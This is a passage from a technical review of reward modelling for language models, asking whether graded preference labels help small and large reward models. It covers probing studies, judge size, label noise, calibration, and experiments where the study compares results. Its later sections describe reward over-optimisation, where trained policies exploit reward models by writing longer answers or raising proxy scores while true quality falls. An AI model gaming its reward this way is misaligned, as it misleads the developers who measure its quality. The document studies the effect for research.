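| Shen and colleagues | 350M to 7B, different families | Binary, with and without reversed labels | Existing preference data | Noise hurt the 7B base model most, but not its chat version |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6B to 4B, one family | Binary, noisy and noiseless | 70B gold reward model | Similar growth curves, with no noisy labels at 4B |
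| *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* | 2B to 8B, two families | Binary, six noise levels | Gold reward models | Classifiers generally beat Bradley–Terry models |

The top three rows are the most relevant, and their results differ. As model size increases, the gain from more detailed labels falls slightly in points in one, stays level in another and depends on the model family in the third. The strongest sign that larger models benefit more comes from Tang and colleagues, whose experiment has no trained reward model. None of the eight studies compares full rankings of text responses with binary comparisons at several reward-model sizes.

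A direct test could need many training runs. Gemma's accuracy in the simulated-grade experiment varied by about 1.0 point between runs. If every model varied that much, detecting an interaction of 1 point would take 64 runs, 16 for each combination of two sizes and two label types. The interaction would then have a standard error of 0.5 points. If the models were as stable as Llama, which varied by about 0.1 points, one run of each combination would be precise enough, apart from error due to the limited number of test questions. Small pilot runs at each size would therefore show, with little compute, how large the full experiment has to be.

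## Why small reward models might not use finer labels

Small reward models can use finer labels. Simulated grades improved models with 1 and 2 billion parameters by 3 to 4 points. But the 1.7-billion-parameter video-ranking model gained nothing from a graded reward that helped the 8-billion-parameter one, and real grades are noisier than simulated ones. A small model may fail to benefit for at least four reasons. It may lack the knowledge to detect the difference that the label records, which is the only one of the four reasons that clearly calls for a larger model. Learning how strong preferences are may interfere with learning their direction. Noise may hide the difference between neighbouring grades. Or the developer may have used training settings that suit binary labels better.

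### Missing knowledge

An annotator might grade response A as much better than response D because D gets the astronomy wrong. A small model that hasn't learned why summers are warm can't detect the error. It can memorise the grade for this pair, but that won't help it judge new pairs.

*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. The student learns only the part of the teacher's knowledge that the training data reveals and that its own parameters can represent. Suppose the teacher's reward gap between A and D is 3, with 2 from accuracy and 1 from completeness. A student that can detect only completeness will learn a gap of about 1, no matter how precise the label is.

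If missing knowledge is the cause, a small model should fail even with clean grades and good training settings, mostly on pairs that require expertise. The 1.5-billion-parameter WorldPM model failed to generalise to any of the objective tests, which fits this pattern, but its labels were binary.

Researchers can test what information a model holds by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input while the model stays fixed. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) probed four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as they processed solutions to mathematics and science problems. A much larger model had rated these solutions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and fluency. The probes reached an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) of 80–90% when separating high ratings (4 and 5) from low ones, but only 50–60% when predicting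 the exact rating.

Lower accuracy on the five scores doesn't by itself show that small models miss fine distinctions, because predicting one of five scores is harder than predicting high or low. If the five scores were equally common, a probe that got the high–low split right 85% of the time and then guessed within each group would find the exact score only 34% of the time. The probes did better than that, so the activations contain information about degree. Larger models from the same family were not consistently better, though most probes had fewer than 100 examples per score to learn from.

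*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) found an even wider gap between the information models contain and what they output. On a benchmark where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 prompted judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time, while probes of the same judges reached 84.6%. Length explains much of this, because always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

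These results are about which of two answers is better, and knowledge of how much better may be harder to recover. On two tests where a judge scores a single answer against a rubric, probes did no better than the judge's own scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because with only one answer there are no differences in length or position to mislead the judge.

A direct test would be to train probes on language models of several sizes to distinguish "slightly better" from "much better", after controlling for length. If the probes succeed on large models and fail on small ones, the small models lack the information needed to make this distinction. If a small model's probe succeeds but a reward model trained on the same grades does not benefit from them, the problem is in the training.

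### Small judges and backward inference

Small models often judge badly when prompted. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) show in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* that missing knowledge is only part of the reason. They tested 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters on most of RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. Three ways of asking for a judgement gave average accuracies of 17% to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. One model scored 1.7% when it compared responses in pairs, which suggests that it rarely gave a usable verdict.

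Their alternative is backward inference. The model reads only the response and writes the instruction that most plausibly produced it. The reward is the overlap in words between this guess and the real instruction. The table compares it with the best of the three judging methods for each kind of question, averaged over the 13 models:

| Questions | Best judging method (%) | Backward inference (%) |
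|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 27.3 | 59.6 |
| Factual accuracy | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 18.0 | 23.3 |
| Mathematics | 21.2 | 27.2 |

Backward inference's relative gain over the strongest judging method was largest for models with about 1 billion parameters, at 75%, compared with 27% for models of about 4 and 7 billion. Small models evidently contain information about relevance that doesn't show up in their verdicts. But on factual accuracy and mathematics, backward inference is barely better than guessing. It would probably give response D a fairly high reward, because even a wrong explanation of the seasons points to a question about the seasons. Wang and colleagues left trained reward models out of the comparison. A scalar reward model avoids some of these failures because it doesn't have to write a verdict.

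### The size of the judge

In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a judge while keeping the rest of the training fixed. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about images and text. A prompted judge compared each reasoning step with a reference solution. The model earned reward for correct answers and matching steps, plus a bonus for other useful steps.

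| Judge | Average accuracy of the trained model (%) | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 63.5 | 449 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 66.2 | 378 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 66.5 | 244 |
| Qwen3, 30B (mixture of experts) | 66.7 | 284 |
| Qwen3, 235B (mixture of experts) | 67.2 | 207 |

Judges with 14 billion parameters or more came within a point of the largest judge, while the 8-billion-parameter judge trailed it by 3.7 points. A simpler reward, which checked only the format and the final answer, gave 64.5%. The detailed reward raised that result by 2.7 points with the largest judge but apparently lowered it by 1.0 with the smallest, assuming the simpler reward works equally well with any judge.

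Xu and colleagues suggest that a mid-sized judge can match steps to a reference solution, but that only a larger one can tell whether an extra step is useful. This would be a clear case of finer judgements needing more capacity, but they did not test the two parts of the reward separately at each size, and they report no error bars for the accuracies. The threshold of about 14 billion parameters also may not apply to trained reward models, which have to score responses without the reference solution that all the judges had.

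Reward models also fail for reasons other than capacity. Each item in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) has four responses in different styles and several requests, with each request written so that one response suits it best. Every request comes in three wordings with the same meaning. A model is consistent if it ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings.

| Model and method | Correct pairs (%) | Consistent rankings (%) |
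|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted to rank all four | 58.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.8 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted to score each response | 58.1 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, trained scalar model | 70.0 | 58.0 |

The largest model was still inconsistent when it wrote out a ranking, and an 8-billion-parameter scalar model was just as accurate and far more consistent. Zhou and Li conclude that the scoring method causes part of this inconsistency. An experiment that compares a small prompted judge with a large trained reward model would mix the effect of the scoring method with the effect of size.

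### Large teachers and small students

The simulated-grade experiment was a form of distillation, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher's outputs, often soft labels. A large reward model labelled the data for small ones, and the most detailed labels worked best.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reviews evidence of a "capacity gap", in which a student learns less from a very large teacher than from a smaller one. *TAID* (2025) reports the same effect in its own experiments with language models. According to *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a strong teacher's outputs may spread probability over many options or depend on reasoning that a small student can't absorb.

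Annotation noise is unlikely to cause this gap, because a teacher always assigns the same probabilities for the same text. Better explanations are missing knowledge or a student with too little capacity to fit everything in the teacher's outputs.

Researchers have narrowed the gap by stopping the teacher's training early, by passing knowledge through models of intermediate size, or, in *TAID*, by gradually moving the target from the student's own predictions to the teacher's. A developer could similarly train a reward model first on binary preference labels, then on three levels, and finally on the full grades. If a small reward model benefits from this sequence but not from starting with the full grades, it had the capacity to use the grades.

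The analogy with distillation is limited because graded preference labels give a small model much less to absorb. A language-model teacher assigns a probability to each of many thousands of possible next words, while a graded label usually has fewer than ten levels. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) warns that findings from soft labels don't carry over directly even to students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning, and questions how much the capacity gap matters in realistic use.

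### Direction against strength

A scalar reward model has to express both the direction and the strength of a preference through one score per response. The gaps between three scores always add up, so the gap between A and D equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and D. Annotators' grades don't have to follow this rule. Suppose they grade the three pairs as follows, and the developer converts the grades to soft labels of 0.65, 0.95 and 0.65:

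| Pair | Grade | Target gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Negligibly better | 0.6 | 0 |
| B over D | Much better | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| A over D | Negligibly better | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The directions agree, so a model trained with the plain loss would easily learn the order A, B, D. But the strengths conflict, because A should lead D by at least as much as B does. The soft-label loss is lowest when A and B have the same reward, so the model no longer prefers A to B.

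A larger scalar model would reach the same compromise on these three pairs. Size would matter only if a small model also had to compromise between different prompts. Suppose a small model relies heavily on one feature, such as whether a response names the correct cause. It has to use the same weight on that feature for both slight and strong preferences. Strong grades may push the weight so high that the feature overrides others in close choices. A larger model could learn when the feature matters less.

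If this is the problem, training on grades should make a small model better at predicting strength and worse at predicting direction. There is little sign of this trade-off at 8 billion parameters. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, the ordered logit predicted held-out grades better than the older losses did and had the highest RewardBench accuracy.

Even much smaller models can learn something about the strength of a preference while learning its direction. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained scalar models with 125 million and 0.5 billion parameters on binary human comparisons. They then used these models to label new pairs for training larger language models. The language models did better when trained only on the 30% of pairs with the widest reward gaps than when trained on all of them. The gaps therefore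 carried useful information, although the human labels recorded only which response was preferred. However, a wide gap may only mean that the pair was easy for the small model to classify, not that people would strongly prefer one response.

The single score seems to lose information. Across the scalar reward models that Mukherjee and Sitaram examined, a middle layer's rank correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the final score's. They did not link this loss to strength labels or to model size.

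A developer could test whether direction and strength compete by giving the reward model two outputs, one trained only on direction and the other only on strength. If the second output helps small models but not large ones, the competition came from fitting both into a single score. If only two separate models avoid the loss in accuracy, the competition is in the layers that the outputs share. Neither a second output nor a second model would supply missing knowledge or remove noise from the grades.

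### Noise between neighbouring grades

Telling "slightly better" from "better" takes more labels than telling which response is preferred. Suppose a grade is a number from −3 to 3 and individual grades have a standard deviation of 1.5. For two groups of pairs whose average grades differ by δ, the difference will be twice its standard error when each group has about

n = 8 × 1.5² / δ²

labels. If the averages are −1.5 and 1.5, two labels per group are enough. If they are 1 and 2, it takes 18. A reward model also has to work out which pairs belong together, and a small one may need more examples to do so. The same data set could then be large enough for a 70-billion-parameter model to learn the grades but too small for a 1-billion-parameter one.

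This explanation predicts that more labels or cleaner ones would let the small model catch up. Afzali and colleagues provide some indirect support. In their main method, each pair's weight in the loss depends on the small annotator model's reward gap. A pair with a gap of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.10 and one with a gap of 3 gets 0.91, so doubtful pairs hardly count. They trained language models of several sizes on these weighted labels or on ordinary human labels for the same pairs. A separate reward model then measured how often each trained model's response beat that of the model before preference training. The table shows how many percentage points the weighted labels added:

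| Size of trained model | Qwen, dialogue | Qwen, summaries | OPT, dialogue | OPT, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B or 1.5B | 9.9 | 8.5 | −1.6 | 5.8 |
| 2.7B or 3B | 7.3 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| 6.7B or 7B | 4.1 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| 13B or 14B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.4 | −0.4 |

The advantage shrank with size in three of the four columns, as expected if doubtful pairs harm small models most. But larger models start from a stronger baseline, so they have less room to improve, and each figure comes from single runs. The two sets of labels also came from different annotators, so the weights may not explain the whole advantage. The models tested were language models trained directly on preferences, not reward models.

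Other results suggest the opposite. Reversing 30% of binary labels hurt the 7-billion-parameter base model more than smaller ones. Moving every HelpSteer2 grade by one step did not visibly harm an 8-billion-parameter model, though nobody seems to have repeated that test on a much smaller one.

A clean test of whether noise or missing knowledge is the obstacle needs several annotators to grade the same pairs. One version of the data would use a single annotator's rating of preference strength, and the other would use the average of five, which cuts the variance of independent errors to a fifth. Both versions should use the majority's choice of the better response, because otherwise the averaged labels would also be more accurate about which response is better. If the small model benefits only from the averaged strengths, noise was the obstacle. If it benefits from neither set of strengths,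 even with many more pairs, missing knowledge becomes more likely.

### Settings chosen for binary labels

Graded losses change how strongly each pair affects training. If the three grades in HelpSteer2 were equally common, the scaled loss would give pairs an average weight of 2, doubling the average gradient for the same reward gaps. With simple gradient descent, this is much like doubling the learning rate. Adam, a more common training algorithm, adjusts its step size, which cancels most of a constant increase, but strong pairs still have more influence than slight ones. Soft labels usually weaken the gradient instead. A learning rate that works well for binary labels may therefore be too high for one graded loss and too low for another, and settings tuned on a large model may not suit a small one.

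Afzali and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. They tried four formulas for turning the annotator model's reward gaps into weights, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and the dialogue data. The scores ranged from 69.2% to 75.2%, while ordinary human labels gave 71.1%. The best formula gives almost no weight to a pair with a tiny gap. A similar formula that gives such pairs a weight of at least 0.5 scored only 70.1%. Researchers who tried only that formula could have concluded that information about preference strength was useless.

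Poor settings can even make a model worse than before training. Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned every parameter of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 human labels with a standard, untuned recipe, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. A probe with just 41 parameters, trained on the same labels, reached 75.3% without changing the judge, so the fine-tuning missed useful information in the labels and the judge's activations. In a separate comparison, LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters, reached 72.4%, while the probe reached 63.4%. These labels were binary, so the experiments show that an unsuitable recipe can waste good labels, but not that small models are especially vulnerable when the labels are graded.

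The test is a separate search for good settings for each combination of model size and label type, with the same number of trial runs for each. The search should cover the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the numbers assigned to the grades. If the small model benefits from finer labels only after this search, the original settings were preventing the gain. It makes sense to run this test first, because unsuitable settings could distort the other tests too. For example, a model with separate outputs for direction and strength might do better only because it suits the old learning rate.

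## What accuracy leaves out

Most of the gains from richer labels so far have been in pairwise accuracy, which depends only on the sign of each reward gap. Strength labels mostly carry information about the size of the gap, so a reward model could learn a lot from them without ranking any more pairs correctly.

These two invented reward models are equally accurate:

| Test pair | Annotators' grade | First model's gap | Second model's gap |
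|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, on the seasons | Slightly better | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| A over D, on the seasons | Much better | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| A safe dose of a medicine over a dangerous one | Much better | −2.0 | 2.5 |
| One poem over another | Slightly better | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each model gets three of the four pairs right. But the first scores the dangerous dose far above the alternative, while the second ranks two acceptable explanations in the wrong order by a small margin. A developer would much rather use the second to train a language model.

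*ResponseRank* introduces a measure that distinguishes them, the Pearson distance correlation. It is the correlation between the true size of each difference and the size of the model's reward gap, ignoring which response is ahead. A value of 0 means that the gaps carry no information about strength, and 1 is ideal. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 3, the first model scores 0 and the second 0.99. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten doesn't change its score, so the measure is suitable for comparing different losses. It can't replace accuracy, because the second model would still score 0.99 if it rated the dangerous dose higher by 2.5.

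### Error counts and error margins

Afsharrad and colleagues provide the main evidence that graded labels improve more than accuracy. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2 with the plain loss and with the symmetric ordered logit, then compared the two models' errors on RewardBench. The error margin is the amount by which a model scores the worse response above the better one.

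| | Plain loss | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 433 | 282 |
| Mean error margin | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest error margin | About 20 | About 2.5 |

They conclude that the grades reduced the number of errors by 35% and that the remaining errors were far less severe, mostly narrow mistakes on ambiguous pairs.

The first conclusion is plausible but uncertain. RewardBench has just under 3,000 pairs, so the difference is about 5 percentage points, only slightly more than the almost 4-point variation in their experiment with shifted grades. The counts are also hard to reconcile with their benchmark results. With 282 errors, the ordered logit model would have an accuracy of about 91%, but its category scores are 94.1% for chat, 72.8% for difficult chat, 89.7% for safety and 80.4% for reasoning. Nearly half of the pairs are in reasoning, so these scores imply many more than 282 errors. The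 counts may come from a different training run.

The second conclusion has a more basic problem, because the two losses set different reward scales. Multiplying every reward by ten would make every error margin ten times as large without changing the number of errors. Nothing in the plain loss limits the gaps between rewards, while the ordered logit's penalty on large thresholds also limits the rewards. In Afsharrad and colleagues' own results on HelpSteer3, preferred responses in the evaluation data settled at rewards of about 0 to 2 with the penalty, and rejected ones at about −1 to −2. Without the penalty, the rewards kept growing, although the labels and the rest of the loss were the same.

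A fair comparison would divide each error margin by a typical reward gap for the same model. Suppose the average gap over all test pairs were 7.7 for the plain model and 1.0 for the ordered logit model. The mean error would then be half a typical gap for both, and the apparent difference in severity would disappear. Afsharrad and colleagues do not report these averages. However, the largest error margin is about 5.2 times the mean for the plain loss and about 5.0 times the mean for the ordered logit, which is consistent with a simple change of scale. Two maximums are weak evidence, but the 87% reduction in the mean margin does not by itself show that the errors are less severe.

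The scale of the rewards matters to anyone who reads them as probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction means 98% confidence in the worse response, while a gap of 0.50 means 62%. The plain model is therefore probably overconfident, but a developer could correct much of this by dividing all its rewards by one number, chosen on held-out pairs. If the ordered logit model's errors were still less confident after the same correction to both models, the grades would have provided information that the binary labels did not.

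In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured how well the confidence of existing reward models matches their accuracy. On RewardBench 2, they used the Plackett–Luce model to turn the scores of four responses into the probability that each one is best. They then grouped responses with similar probabilities and checked how often those responses were the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. One explanation they suggest is that a small slip in mathematics can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less closely. They leave the effect of poor calibration on language-model training to future work.

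### How well the models predict strength

Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their method predicts the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time on held-out data. That figure is an approximate reading from the HelpSteer3 validation curves, where the model also got the exact grade about 55% of the time. The 72.5% in their table of held-out results comes from a different data set, the 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs.

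Chance alone can't explain a difference of more than 12 points, since the standard error of the lower figure is about 2 points. HelpSteer3's grades may be easier to learn because it has several times as many training pairs, and its mix of grades may be more predictable. Afsharrad and colleagues also used validation accuracy to choose which version of each model to keep, so the validation figure could be slightly inflated. The 72.5% figure is the right one to compare with the older losses, because Afsharrad and colleagues tested all the methods on those 448 pairs.

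Even the 72.5% figure should be compared with a baseline. Across HelpSteer2, about 22% of items have a score of zero and about 33% are slight preferences. If the test pairs have a similar mix, a model that always predicted "about equal" would be within one grade about 55% of the time, with an average error between 1.2 and 1.7 grades. The ordered logit does better than this baseline, with an average error of 1.06 grades. The three older losses do worse, with average errors of 1.7 to 2.7 grades.

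That result may understate how well the older losses learn strength. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds for these models on their training pairs. If a model has partly memorised those pairs, its reward gaps will differ on new pairs, and the thresholds won't fit them. The scaled-loss model was within two grades on 77.5% of the training pairs but only 44.0% of the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on a separate set of pairs would show whether the older losses fail to learn strength or only capture it on a different scale. These predictions all come from 8-billion-parameter models, so they don't show whether larger reward models predict strength better.

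### Over-optimisation and reward-model size

Training pushes the policy, the language model that learns from the reward model, towards responses with high rewards, including those that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Pairwise accuracy on a fixed test set can miss this because the policy soon writes responses unlike those in the test set.

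Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A gold reward model supplied the labels and measured true quality. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 examples, and varied the size of the reward model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The gain in gold reward followed

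best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement for best-of-N, and β measures how strongly the reward model's errors limit the policy's improvement. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with reward-model size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size, and only β changed. Policies optimized against larger reward models reached higher peak performance.

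A small change in β can greatly change the gain from best-of-N, which peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak gain is 1.0, at about N = 150. If β falls to 0.20, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to about N = 1,400. Richer labels might lower β by correcting the scores of a few badly overrated responses, which would hardly affect accuracy on ordinary pairs. The 2022 experiments can't show whether they do, because the labels recorded only which response had the higher gold reward. The models in those experiments are also several generations old.

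*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect of size with newer models. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained scalar Qwen2.5 reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. The reward models' scores on RewardBench rose only from 92.0 to 95.2. They then used reward models from this range to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy and tested it on Arena Hard.

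The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best Arena Hard score after a correction for style. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy earned higher rewards by writing longer answers, and its score depended heavily on whether the test corrected for style. Response length was much steadier with the 72-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher, although the preference training contained no mathematics prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that once a reward model scores above about 90 on RewardBench, its resistance to exploits such as longer answers matters more than a further gain in its accuracy.

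They could make the smaller reward model more usable by changing the policy training. All three runs in this table penalised the policy for moving too far from its starting point:

| Training with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | Arena Hard | Arena Hard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
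| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Bounding the rewards kept training stable for longer and raised the ordinary score by 2.1 points, but the style-corrected score fell by 0.8. The extra training may have improved style more than substance. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was already stable, and these changes made little difference.

The experiment comes close to what a test of label detail needs, with four reward-model sizes in one family and human strength grades for much of the training data. But Wang and colleagues used the grades only to drop HelpSteer3 items with a score of zero, then trained every reward model with the plain loss, which ignores preference strength.

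### Generative reward models in policy training

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) covered a wider range of sizes. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two short stories. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, itself trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes. Some judges wrote only a verdict, and others reasoned first.

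Each judge then trained a policy through online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy learned from that choice before writing new stories. The gold judge rated the results on the Elo scale.

The judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but the judges that gave only a verdict produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons. The two types of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

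Within a single training run, a more accurate version of a judge could also train a worse policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. In another run, a policy's rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the judge it was trained against rose from 1,808 to 1,971. The two judges' scales aren't comparable, but the ratings moved in opposite directions, which is a clear sign of over-optimisation.

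Size usually helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, these were the average gold ratings of the five best versions from each run:

| Judge size | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

Across all 16 runs in the matched comparisons, the fitted slope is 136 Elo points per doubling of judge size for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The judge kept improving the policy even when the judge was the larger model. With so few runs and no repeats, these slopes only describe the results.

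The gold judge may also favour policies trained by judges like itself, since it came from the same model family as the others and gave only verdicts. When Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the policy trained by the verdict-only judge 42 times, close to an even split. A high gold rating didn't guarantee varied writing either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

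The experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality and that judge size affects policy quality in ways accuracy doesn't capture. It doesn't measure the gain from richer preference labels, because all the judges learned from binary labels and gave binary verdicts. Even a judge that could estimate the strength of each preference could convey it only through its choice of winner.

### Where the label gain could differ

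Like accuracy, best-of-N selection uses only the order of the rewards, but it depends most on which response comes first. Suppose the correct order of the seasons responses is A, B, C, D. One reward model orders them D, A, B, C and another C, B, A, D. Both get three of the six pairs right. With best-of-four, the first model selects D, which gets the astronomy wrong, while the second selects C, which is a good answer. Strength labels could teach a reward model to avoid the first model's mistake, because all three of its errors involve D. If they changed the order from the first to the second, the label gain would be zero in accuracy but large in best-of-N.

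Accuracy could also improve without changing which response best-of-N selects, if graded labels mainly correct the order of poor responses. Better-spaced rewards don't help best-of-N either, unless they change which response ranks first.

In policy training, the spacing can matter, depending on the algorithm:

| Use of the reward model | What affects the result | Effect of multiplying all rewards by ten |
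|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Which of two responses scores higher | None |
| Best-of-N | Which of N responses scores highest | None |
| Online DPO with verdicts | Which of two new responses wins | None |
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | Relative gaps within a group of new responses | None |
| Reinforcement learning with raw rewards and a KL penalty | Relative and absolute gaps | Makes the penalty relatively weaker |

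Even with online DPO, two reward models that make equally many errors can train different policies. Raychev and colleagues point out that the effect of a reversed label on the policy depends on the pair, so it matters which pairs the reward model gets wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization also uses the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, so strength labels can help in a second way if the reward model can still estimate preference strength for the policy's new responses.

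These gains could grow or shrink with reward-model size. Small reward models are easier to exploit, so they have more to gain if graded labels prevent large errors. The 72-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was already steady with binary labels and may have had little left to gain. But graded labels won't stop a small model from rewarding length if it can't recognise a better answer in any other way, and they could make the problem worse if annotators strongly prefer longer answers. In that case, only the larger model would learn to use the grades for something other than length.

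No one seems to have published a measurement of how much richer labels help best-of-N or policy training at several reward-model sizes. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* compares levels of label detail at two sizes, but only by accuracy. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N at several sizes, but only with binary labels. Chittepu and colleagues improved a policy's responses without improving its accuracy, but they did so in an experiment with only one size.

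Researchers could start with best-of-N, which would take less compute than policy training. They could train reward models of each size in one family, with and without the grades, and have them all score the same large pool of responses. One round of scoring would be enough to select responses for every N up to the size of the pool. People, or a strong judge from another model family, would then rate the selected responses. Policy training would need a separate run for each reward model, and each run would need several repeats because the training adds more random variation.
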